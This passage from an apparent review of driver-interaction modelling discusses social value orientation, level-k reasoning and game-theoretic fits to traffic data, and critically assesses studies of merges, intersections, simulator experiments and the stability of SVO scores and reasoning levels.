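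Continued yielding in this test does not prove that T is selfish. A driver whose angle is above 63.4° also yields both times, and so does a 45° driver who expects M to push in regardless.

A switch to holding does not quite prove that T cares about M either, because a selfish T who considers M's incentives might also switch. Suppose T believes that M expects to be let in 80 percent of the time and has a precision of 1.5. When M's gain is 4, going is worth 1.2 to M, and T expects M to go with a probability of 86 percent. When the gain is 1, going is worth −1.2, and the probability falls to 14 percent. A selfish T should yield only if that probability is above 20 percent, so this driver yields in the first case and holds in the second. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would have to change M's gain without changing what T expects M to do.

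Observing choices at different stakes also helps to narrow down the angle. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy, 2021) analyses a leader-follower lane change in which the follower gives weight α to the other driver's reward and 1 − α to their own. One choice reveals only whether α is above or below a threshold. In the merge, if T yields when M gains 4, α must be above 1/3, which corresponds to an angle above 26.6°. If T never makes errors, more yields at the same stakes add no information. But if T then holds when M gains only 1, the angle must be between 26.6° and 63.4°.

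An autonomous car that only watches may never learn this much about a driver. Geary and colleagues show that a leader who maximises only expected reward can settle on an action to which every follower responds in the same way. The leader learns nothing from the response and so repeats the action. To prevent this, they add a bonus for exploring, based on how much the information would change the leader's expected reward. In one example, once the leader has learned enough to secure the best outcome, a bonus for reducing uncertainty rises from 0.45 to 0.6 for a further probe, while their bonus falls from 1.25 to 0.41. Similarly, M needs to know whether T's angle is above 26.6°, but not whether it is 40° or 60°.

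### Why recordings rarely contain the comparison

M's gain from going first and M's assertiveness tend to rise together. A driver who is about to run out of ramp has the most to gain and is also the most likely to force a way in. If drivers in T's position yield more often to such drivers, they may be responding to M's need or to the danger of M forcing a way in.

Much of M's gain also cannot be observed. Drivers usually cannot see each other's goals, as Tian and colleagues argued in *SocialDriveGen*, and an analyst who has only positions and speeds knows even less. Most recordings follow a car along one short stretch of road, so they seldom show the same T facing two merging cars with different amounts to gain.

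Economists who study competition between firms have a similar problem. If they can't assume that firms predict their rivals correctly, they have to estimate both what each firm wants and what it believes. According to the review *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), they can separate the two with an exclusion restriction and reliable estimates of beliefs at two points. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some measurable variable affects one part of a model but not another. A typical example is a cost that affects a rival's profit but not the firm's own. If T is selfish, M's gain could be such a variable, because it changes what M is likely to do without changing what T wants. But if T cares about M, M's gain is also part of T's reward, so the assumption fails for the drivers the SVO model describes.

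No amount of recorded driving would solve the problem without assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable rule for turning rewards into actions. A T who always yields may want to let M in and choose well, or want to keep M out and choose the worst action every time. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The merge test works only because it is limited to two plausible kinds of driver.

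In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) does this for a game in which two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or passes. In the usual version, the pot grows with each pass. Selfish players who reason backwards from the last move would take the larger share on the first turn, but only 37 of 662 games ended there in a well-known 1992 experiment. Altruism, errors and level-k reasoning can all explain passing, and researchers could not tell these explanations apart using the two common versions of the game.

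Iriberri and colleagues therefore designed 16 versions of the game with payoffs that made the explanations predict different moves. Level-k and quantal response equilibrium together explained most of the choices that departed from the equilibrium, with each model fitting different people, and social preferences explained almost none. Altruism can still affect play through what players believe about their opponents. Healy (2024) measured participants' preferences and beliefs separately, and found that selfish players cooperated by passing early because they correctly expected altruistic opponents to pass back.

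### A game fitted to 819 vehicles

Researchers cannot control recorded traffic in this way, but they can use a detailed model to examine how much the trajectories reveal about drivers. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a differential game to car trajectories from Washington, D.C. Players in a differential game choose their motion continuously, so a single calculation produces both the order in which the cars pass and their exact paths.

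Each vehicle has ten parameters. Seven concern the driver's own trip: a preferred speed, and weights on keeping to that speed, steering gently, accelerating gently, reaching the destination, and arriving with the right speed and heading. The other three are a weight on keeping a gap to the car ahead, a weight on avoiding predicted conflicts with crossing traffic, and a delay in perceiving other vehicles. Each driver minimises their own cost, and a program searches for a Nash equilibrium among up to six vehicles. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium to compute how a conflict ends, but do not claim that drivers solve games in their heads.

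The recordings come from the evening rush hour at four intersections, three of them with traffic lights. To fit the model, the program adjusted one vehicle's parameters at a time, solved the whole game again, and kept the change if the simulated paths came closer to the recorded ones. The average error for 819 vehicles was 1.00 metre. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator that moves cars by fixed rules, had an error of 1.46 metres after similar tuning.

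Much of this accuracy came from information that would not be available in advance. The program was given where and when each vehicle would end up, and it tuned the parameters to the same path that it then scored. On 96 vehicles not used for fitting, the error was 2.47 metres with average parameters and the real end point and time. When the program was given only each vehicle's route, as in a real simulation, the error was 7.42 metres. Most of this error was in timing, partly because the recordings do not include the traffic light phases.

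Khakpour and colleagues also built two variants with the same costs and fitted each one separately. In the independent variant, each driver plans around fixed predictions of the others, assuming they will not react. In the cooperative variant, the vehicles jointly minimise the total cost. The table gives average position errors in metres when only the route is known. In the cross-validation, the program predicted each of the 819 vehicles with parameters estimated from other cases. The last column covers the 521 vehicles that had another vehicle nearby to interact with. The learned-reward model uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function for all drivers.

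| Model | 96 held-out vehicles | Cross-validation, all | Cross-validation, interacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested game | 7.42 | 7.45 | 7.62 |
| Independent planning | 7.79 | 7.78 | 8.09 |
| Cooperative planning | 7.91 | 7.77 | 8.04 |
| Learned reward | 8.03 | 8.38 | 8.55 |
| SUMO | 11.69 | 11.06 | 10.68 |

In cross-validation, the self-interested game's error was 0.33 metres lower than that of independent planning and 0.32 metres lower than that of cooperative planning, a reduction of about 4 percent. The difference was larger among interacting vehicles (0.47 and 0.42 metres) and much smaller among the rest (0.07 and 0.15 metres), as expected if the benefit comes from modelling interaction. But the advantage depends on the program's inputs. When these included each held-out vehicle's end point but not its arrival time, all five models had errors between 4.09 and 4.41 metres, and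 none was significantly better than the game.

### What the Washington study implies for levels and SVO

None of the ten parameters is a reasoning level or an SVO angle, so the study doesn't test either model directly, but its variants resemble special cases of both. The independent variant uses fixed predictions in which the other cars drive to their destinations as if they were alone, which amounts to putting every driver at level 1. The cooperative variant weights everybody's costs equally, much like an angle of 45° for every driver, and the self-interested game corresponds to 0°.

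The results are therefore modest evidence against treating every driver as level 1 or every driver as prosocial. They leave open whether predictions would improve with a mixture of levels or with an angle estimated for each driver, which helped in the merges that Schwarting and colleagues studied. On the vehicles used for fitting, the three versions had errors of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05 metres. A model with ten adjustable parameters per vehicle can reproduce the recorded paths under almost any assumption about how drivers take account of each other. A good fit is therefore very weak evidence for a model's assumptions about how drivers reason or care about others.

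Khakpour and colleagues also checked which parameters they could identify from the recordings. For 120 vehicles, they set each parameter to nine different values while keeping the others fixed, and solved the game again for each value. If the error did not rise by at least 5 centimetres or 5 percent, whichever was larger, on either side of the fitted value, they judged the parameter not identifiable for that driver. They tested the interaction parameters only on drivers to whom those parameters applied.

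| Parameter | Drivers tested | Not identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping to the preferred speed | 120 | 0% |
| Weight on accelerating gently | 120 | 6% |
| Weight on the gap to the car ahead | 28 | 21% |
| Preferred speed | 120 | 37% |
| Perception delay | 68 | 50% |
| Weight on avoiding conflicts | 55 | 71% |
| Weight on the final heading | 120 | 96% |

The conflict weight is hard to identify because drivers at these intersections rarely came close to a conflict. The weight applies to a penalty proportional to exp(−d²/18), where d is the distance in metres that the model predicts between two vehicles up to 1.5 seconds ahead. This factor is 0.61 at 3 metres, 0.01 at 9 metres and less than 0.0001 at 13 metres. The typical predicted distance in the recorded crossings was between 9 and 13 metres, so even a tenfold change in the weight hardly changed how the simulated cars moved.

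The conflict weight becomes important when cars get close. Khakpour and colleagues simulated 93 tighter conflicts, in which two vehicles would have arrived within two seconds of each other. Raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share that ended in a collision from 43 to 12 percent. Adding a high steering weight and a stiffer barrier against contact eliminated the remaining collisions. They recommend choosing the conflict weight to meet safety targets. This is reasonable for a simulator, but a weight chosen this way reflects the engineer's goals rather than the behaviour of drivers in Washington.

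This gap in the data also affects any estimate of SVO. Suppose T is an egoist who dislikes having M close alongside, and this discomfort lowers the value of holding from 4 to 1. T then yields for purely selfish reasons, but an analyst who leaves out the discomfort will conclude that T's angle is above 26.6°.

Reasoning levels have the same problem, because how sure T must be that M will wait before going depends on how much T would lose in a crash. If T would lose 55 instead of 10, T should yield whenever the chance that M goes is above 5 percent, rather than 20 percent. An analyst who doesn't know the size of this loss can't infer from a yield what T expected M to do.

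The perception delay is also hard to predict for new drivers. Adjusting it for each interacting driver lowered the fitted error from 0.93 to 0.88 metres, with a median delay of 1.31 seconds. The held-out drivers' delays were unknown, so Khakpour and colleagues tried group averages based on manoeuvre and whether the intersection had lights. Using these averages raised the error from 7.42 to 7.66 metres, and the main comparison set the delay to zero. They conclude that the delay is specific to each driver and that a group average does not capture it. Some of the improvement in fit may also be overfitting, since the recordings were not enough to determine the delay for half of the drivers tested.

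An average reasoning level or SVO angle could fail in the same way. If half of all drivers are at 0° and half at 60°, a planner that assumes 30° for everyone will expect every T in the merge to yield. Khakpour and colleagues therefore suggest generating realistic traffic by giving each simulated vehicle all ten parameters of one randomly chosen real driver. With the route alone, group averages reproduced 81 percent of the spread in vehicles' average speeds, and the random draws reproduced 92 percent.

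### Who changes speed first

The models also differ in whether drivers choose at the same moment or one after the other, and modellers usually decide this in advance. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for signs of both patterns in 11,879 interactions from six collections of recorded traffic. The collections cover highways, intersections, roundabouts and city streets, and include highD, inD and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The method works as follows:

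1. Find pairs of vehicles in which one follows the other, one merges towards the other's lane, or their paths conflict. Merging and conflicting vehicles must reach the shared space within one second of each other.
2. Keep the pair only if at least one vehicle's speed varies much more than is normal for that vehicle.
3. Estimate the speed each vehicle would have had on its route, allowing for bends and stop lines. A change of behaviour begins when the real speed differs from this by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds.
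4. Call the interaction concurrent if the two vehicles' changes fall within 0.4 seconds of each other, sequential if they are further apart, and one-sided if only one vehicle changes.
5. In sequential interactions, check whether the order persists. The order is stable if it reverses fewer than two times.

Li and colleagues link concurrent changes to games with simultaneous moves, for which modellers usually compute a Nash equilibrium. They link a stable order to leader-follower games. The table shows how much the percentages varied between the collections.

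| Interaction | Concurrent | Sequential | One-sided | Stable order, among sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 45–52% | 41–55% | 0–7% | 80–100% |
| Merging | 44–59% | 34–48% | 1–9% | 81–97% |
| Conflicting paths | 34–55% | 34–53% | 3–13% | 83–96% |

Neither pattern dominates, so a model that applies one of them to every encounter will often get the timing wrong. The evidence for lasting leader and follower roles is weaker than the last column suggests, because the typical interaction lasted 2.2 to 3.5 seconds. That leaves little time for two reversals, and if each driver changes speed only once, the order is stable by definition.

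A driver who acts second may not be responding to the first driver. Li and colleagues found a measurable response in about 41 percent of the pairs they could assess. They excluded pairs in which the second vehicle did not respond at all, so the share among all pairs would be lower. About 64 percent of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is very little time for a driver to notice another car's change of speed and move a foot to the brake. Some of these drivers were probably reacting to something both drivers had seen, such as a queue ahead.

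Li and colleagues point out that timing doesn't establish what drivers know, what they want or how they decide. For example, a level-1 T who expects M to push in may ease off before M moves. T then looks like the leader because T acts first, even though T is giving way.

### How the wrong game distorts a driver's type

Mistaking the order of moves can completely change the estimate of T's type. When M has already committed to the gap, even an egoistic T yields, so the yield contains no information about T's angle. But an analyst who assumes that T's choice settled who went first will take the yield as a sign of concern for M. More data of this kind strengthens the error. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one yield raises the analyst's belief that T is prosocial from 50 to 87 percent, and three raise it to 99.7 percent.

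Real merges show a similar effect. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, took 30 forced merges from the INTERACTION dataset and estimated how much drivers valued safety, progress and comfort. They did this three times with the same features but different assumptions about the game:

- When the program inferred each driver's quantal level, merging drivers balanced all three goals, while drivers on the main road cared mostly about progress and comfort.
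- When everybody was at level 1, both groups appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort.
- With leader and follower roles fixed in advance, merging drivers again favoured safety and comfort. For drivers on the main road, the result depended on the random starting point. Some runs emphasised safety and others progress.

The drivers on the main road thus look cautious or impatient depending on the assumed game. The level-1 version is biased because, if the program can't attribute a driver's behaviour to what the driver expected, it has to attribute it to what the driver wanted.

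On 15 further merges, the version with inferred levels reproduced 93 percent of the decisions about whether to yield, compared with 73 percent when every driver was assumed to be at level 1 and 60 percent with fixed roles. These percentages match 14, 11 and 9 merges out of 15. In an example merge, both drivers in the level-1 version hesitated until the merging car had almost run out of road, like the two level-1 drivers in the merge table. The comparison supports letting levels vary, but the sample is small, and nobody knows the drivers' real priorities. Tian and colleagues also assumed that each driver's level stays constant, although they noticed drivers competing for the upper hand at the start of some encounters.

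Mistaken assumptions about beliefs can also distort estimates of preferences in settings other than traffic. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* covers a study which found that Burger King's expectations about its competitor were biased. Assuming that those expectations were correct made competition appear to matter much less than it did.

Errors of this kind can also cause collisions when two drivers are learning about each other at the same time. Many estimators assume that the other driver already knows the autonomous car's type. Suppose M edges forward because it wrongly believes that T is patient. If T assumes that M knows how impatient T is, T will take M to be far more aggressive than M is. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, simulated pairs of cars at an intersection, each with a hidden level of aggressiveness.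 There were no collisions in 300 runs when both cars knew each other's type, but there were 12 when each car wrongly assumed that the other already knew its type.

The number fell to 4 with an estimator that also tracked what the other car had learned, and to zero when each car also chose its movements partly to reveal its own type. But both cars started with the same initial estimates, and each knew how the other learned. Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that an autonomous car may not know how a human driver learns, and would have to estimate that too.

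## Experiments with human participants

In an experiment, the researcher can control one of the cars, repeat an encounter with the same stakes, and measure participants' preferences outside the driving task with a test such as the slider measure.

### Three kinds of automated car

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had drivers meet an automated car at a virtual junction without traffic lights. They recruited 56 licensed drivers in New York City, of whom six dropped out with motion sickness. The other 50, whose average age was 27, wore a virtual-reality headset and used a steering wheel and pedals. The automated car matched the participant's speed on the approach so that both would arrive together. It then behaved in one of three ways:

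- The non-yielding car drove straight through.
- The yielding car slowed down and crept up to the junction before crossing.
- The responsive car consulted a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers, and kept slowing down until the network judged that it should cross.

Each participant met each car once in each of four road layouts, for a total of 12 encounters. In three layouts, half the participants had the right of way and half did not. In the fourth, both cars turned left from opposite directions and neither had clear priority. Yang and colleagues found that the responsive car caused less stress and hesitation than the other two.

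*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) uses the same encounters to study how drivers adjusted their speed. Its trial counts show how much the car's behaviour affected who went first.

| Automated car | Encounters | Participant crossed first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-yielding | 195 | 5% |
| Responsive | 200 | 58% |
| Yielding | 199 | 76% |

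Participants crossed before the non-yielding car in only 5 percent of encounters, which is unsurprising because they had to race it to do so. They crossed before the car that slowed down in 76 percent. In the rest, they held back even though the car was already slowing, and it eventually crossed first. Two level-1 drivers in the merge table hesitate in much the same way. Right of way mattered most with the responsive car. Participants who had it crossed first in 69 percent of those encounters, and participants without it in 45 percent.

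Broaddus and colleagues summarised the drivers' reactions with response maps. A response map is a formula that predicts how hard a driver will accelerate or brake from the recent movements of both cars:

acceleration = weights · own recent positions + weights · other car's recent positions + constant.

"Recent" means a three-second window that ends half a second earlier, to allow for reaction time. A program found the weights that minimised the squared error. Unlike level-k and SVO models, the formula does not assume that drivers maximise anything.

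The researchers had enough data to fit 31 maps, each for a different combination of layout, right of way, type of car and order of crossing. In 19 of them, drivers braked as the automated car came close, waited while it crossed, and then accelerated. Other maps changed with the type of car. When both cars turned left from roads at right angles, drivers braked near the yielding and responsive cars but accelerated towards the non-yielding car, which was soon out of the way. When the cars came from opposite directions, drivers accelerated early if they faced the yielding car and held back if they faced either of the others.

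Broaddus and colleagues compared the maps by eye, without effect sizes or significance tests. Selection may also explain some of the contrast, because all the maps compared come from encounters in which the automated car crossed first. Those encounters include almost all the participants who met the non-yielding car, but only the hesitant quarter of those who met the yielding one.

The evidence that the maps fit the data is also weak. Acceleration runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and every map had a mean squared error below 1, which the paper compares with a maximum of 4. But a model that always predicts zero would also have an error of at most 1. Each map also pools many participants, so it describes how people in general respond to a type of car, not how drivers differ.

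### A crossing game played for points

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, reduced a road crossing to a keyboard game. One player moved a pedestrian and the other a car along fixed paths that crossed, and each could only speed up or slow down. In each group of three participants, two played each other while the third played a computer, and nobody knew who their opponent was. The 96 participants played 3,456 games against each other, lasting about six seconds each.

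Both players started with 50 points and lost some whenever they changed speed. The first to cross gained 50. After a collision, the car's player ended with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150. Ignoring points lost by changing speed, a player who crossed first without a collision ended with 100, and one who waited ended with 50. The car's player should therefore insist on going first only if the probability that the pedestrian will give way is above 75 percent. The pedestrian's threshold is 80 percent. Both are close to M's 71 percent in the merge table.

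The starting positions and speeds influenced who went first. Cramér's V, a measure of association that ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.25 for position and 0.18 for speed. When neither player had a head start, the car was still more likely to cross first, as expected from its smaller penalty.

Yang and colleagues also computed an SVO angle for each player at every moment of the game. They used no questionnaire. The angle is arctan(reward to other / reward to self), with

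reward to other = exp(other's average speed so far)

reward to self = exp(own average speed so far + own current speed − typical speed).

A scaling factor makes the speeds of pedestrians and cars comparable. Suppose the typical speed is 3 on this scale and both players have averaged 3. If one now moves at 4 and the other at 2, their angles are 20° and 70°, which add up to 90°. The sum is about 40° if both move at 4 and about 140° if both move at 2.

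In the best-coordinated games, the sum of the two players' angles quickly settled near 90°. In games that ended in a collision, it stayed below 90°. Yang and colleagues infer that people coordinate well when their social values complement each other. But the formula nearly guarantees this pattern. Two angles add up to 90° when their tangents multiply to 1, and the average speeds cancel out in that product, leaving only the players' current speeds. The sum is below 90° whenever the two players together are moving faster than is typical, so the finding amounts to people colliding when neither slows down. The formula also gives a selfish player who brakes to avoid a crash the same high angle as a generous one.

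The researchers then wrote instructions for language models based on three principles: keep the outcome predictable, complement the other player's choice, and respect whoever has the advantage. Language models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the researchers trained small neural networks to copy one model's decisions under each of four sets of instructions. Another 24 people played 72 games each against these networks.

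With the norm-based instructions, the two players' combined score was 43 percent higher than when two people played each other, and almost four times as high as with a bare description of the task. The published percentages imply that two people averaged about 42 points each, while the norm-based network averaged 52 and its human opponent 68, so most of the improvement went to the human. When people played a network that copied a model told to put avoiding collisions first, the combined score was about 107, compared with 84 for two people and 120 for the norm-based network and its opponent. Prioritising collision avoidance was therefore enough to produce nearly two thirds of the gain over two human players.

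### Drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators

Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, repeated the same conflicts with the same people. They linked a driving simulator, built from a real Jaguar on a moving platform, to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected street. Each of 32 pairs met 40 times, at crossings with and without zebra markings, with the car between three and seven seconds away. The researchers asked both participants to imagine they were late for an important meeting, so that everybody had a similar reason to hurry.

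The study compared conventional game models with behavioural ones. The conventional models used the Nash equilibrium in which both sides randomise.

In the behavioural models, each person forms a preference for going or waiting in small steps. At each step, the person weights the payoffs of the two options by their current guess about what the other person prefers, and adds the result to a running total that fades from step to step. The other person's preferences develop in the same way, so the guesses change too.

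In predicting who went first, the proposed behavioural model had a root-mean-square error 70 percent lower than the conventional baseline at zebra crossings and 67 percent lower at unmarked ones. It could also predict which encounters would take longest to resolve. Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users do not behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts.

The test supports only a narrower conclusion, because the conventional models used only the randomised equilibrium. The equilibria in which one side definitely goes and the other waits could still describe many encounters, especially at a zebra crossing, where British traffic rules give the pedestrian priority. Some of the models also had revised payoffs that took the right of way into account, and better payoffs can reduce the error regardless of how people reason.

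The result does not favour reasoning levels either, because the behavioural model has none. Kalantari and colleagues cite laboratory work in which this model predicted new choices better than level-k and the cognitive hierarchy did. The figures also do not carry over directly to a merge, since a pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision than a driver and can stop within a step.

### When a crash costs nothing

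A crash in a driving simulator is at worst unpleasant. Suppose it feels like a loss of 2 in the merge table instead of 10. M should then go if the probability that T yields is above 33 percent, instead of 71 percent, and T should hold unless the probability that M goes is above 43 percent, instead of 20 percent. Both would act more aggressively than on a real ramp. An analyst who assumed a loss of 10 might attribute this to a low SVO, or to a belief that the other driver would yield.

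Yang and colleagues (2025) accept that people may drive differently in a simulator, but argue that simulators can still show the relative effects of different behaviours. This holds if the lack of real danger affects all conditions equally. It may not, because a car that never yields would frighten drivers most on a real road.

Points and pay can restore some of the consequences that decisions have in real driving. In the crossing game, participants' pay depended on their final ranking, and the top earners received twice as much as the lowest. But a player paid by rank can benefit from reducing the other's reward, whereas Yang and colleagues exclude competitive angles because, they argue, no player benefits from doing so.

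### From a test score to a decision on the road

Kalantari and colleagues found that behaviour varied greatly from pair to pair, and SVO might explain part of this variation. Participants filled in personality questionnaires after the experiment, and the public dataset, *Data for "Driver-pedestrian interactions at unsignalized crossings are not in line with the Nash equilibrium"*, includes their SVO as well as their movements. The 2023 paper does not analyse the questionnaires, but researchers could use the data to check whether drivers with higher SVO scores yielded more often.

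The correlation would have to be fairly strong to show up. With 32 drivers, anything weaker than about 0.35 is hard to distinguish from zero. Measurement error also shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the driving measure).

If the two reliabilities are 0.79 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.31. A null result from 32 drivers would therefore not show that SVO is irrelevant to driving.

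Evidence from outside driving suggests caution. *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis of its participants, in which slider scores correlated only weakly with the prosocial acts they reported in everyday life.

Courtesy on the road may also depend on who benefits. Mujcic and Frijters (2011), in *Altruism in Society*, observed 959 encounters between commuters at intersections in Brisbane, Australia. Whether drivers gave way depended partly on the other driver's sex and car. Drivers of more luxurious cars were 18 percentage points less likely to receive kind treatment from people of lower status. A model that gives T a single angle can't represent this, because T's angle would have to vary with M.

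### Reasoning levels from game to game

A planner could carry a driver's reasoning level from one encounter to the next only if people tend to keep the same level. Georganas, Healy and Weber (*On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, 2015) tested whether people do, using two families of games with 116 students.

In one of the undercutting games, two players each pick a number from 1 to 7. If one player picks 4 or lower, the other wins $10 from them by picking exactly one less. If one player picks a number above 4, the other wins $10 from them by picking 4. If level 0 picks at random, level 1 picks 4, level 2 picks 3 and level 3 picks 2. In the guessing games, each player tries to match a given multiple of the other's guess. The table shows how often a student had the same estimated level in both games or both families of games.

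| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in one family did not help predict their level in the other. When two students had different levels in both families, the one with the higher level in the first was slightly more likely than not to have the lower level in the second. Tests of intelligence, memory and the ability to read emotions generally did not predict students' levels.

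Some of this instability could be measurement error. Only 14 percent of choices in the guessing games exactly matched a level's prediction, so a statistical model had to assign most of the levels.

Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) did not rely on such a model alone in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*. They varied each player's payoffs separately, much as one could vary M's gain from going first. In three of their five types of game, a level-1 player should respond only to changes in their own payoffs, and a level-2 player only to changes in the other player's payoffs.

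In the working-paper version, Cooper and colleagues report that only about 20 percent of participants clearly followed either pattern within a given type of game, and almost nobody kept to the same pattern across all three types. Using a statistical model that allowed for errors, they classified 89 percent of people as mixing levels. About half of these drew a new level for every game, and the rest drew one for each type of game. People were more likely to use a higher level when it paid better.

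The group's mixture of levels was stable enough to predict its overall play in a new type of game. This supports using a distribution of levels to simulate traffic, but not assigning a level to a particular driver. Cooper and colleagues also found that forcing each person to have one level greatly increased the estimated amount of error. The same assumption in a driving model would make λ too low, because a change of level would count as a mistake.

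Merges resemble each other more than undercutting games resemble guessing games, so a driver's reasoning level might stay the same from one ramp to another but help little in predicting how the same driver turns left. Participants in both laboratory studies also chose without feedback, whereas drivers see the results of their choices every day.

### SVO scores over four years

SVO scores remain stable for longer. In 2015, Frei and colleagues gave the slider measure to 1,009 people in the United States, with real money at stake, and invited them back five times. By the last round in 2019, 397 remained, and those who had dropped out did not differ systematically in their SVO. The rank correlation with the first score was 0.79 after a week, 0.66 after a year, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. In the Dutch panel studied by de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, correlations between monthly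 scores were at least 0.66 over half a year.

If measurement error is the only reason the one-week figure is below 1, people's underlying orientation correlates at about 0.58/0.79, or 0.73, over four years. That is stable enough to call SVO a trait, although it can change over time.

Some parts of the score were more stable over time than others. People were fairly consistent about whether they considered the other person's benefit at all. Their choices between prosocial and altruistic divisions, or between individualistic and competitive ones, varied much more, with four-year correlations of 0.24 and 0.31. It may therefore be easier to estimate whether T cares about M than exactly how much.

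The comparison with reasoning levels is not quite fair, because the SVO studies repeated the same six questions while the studies of reasoning changed the game. Frei and colleagues found that single decisions about dividing money or cooperating were less stable than the slider score. A merge is also a single decision, so yielding once is a poor measure of T's SVO, even if T would get the same score next year.

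A stable score also does not explain why angles estimated from traffic change sharply within a single merge. An autonomous car that met T again could therefore start from an earlier estimate, but should be ready to abandon it quickly.

People may also change how they drive as automated cars become more common. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* describes an experiment that varied the share of defensively driven automated cars on the road. A higher share led aggressive drivers to drive more aggressively at both left turns and lane changes, while moderate drivers changed their decisions only at lane changes. It had no significant effect on defensive drivers. A planner that relied on estimates from today's traffic could therefore underestimate how often aggressive drivers will refuse to yield.
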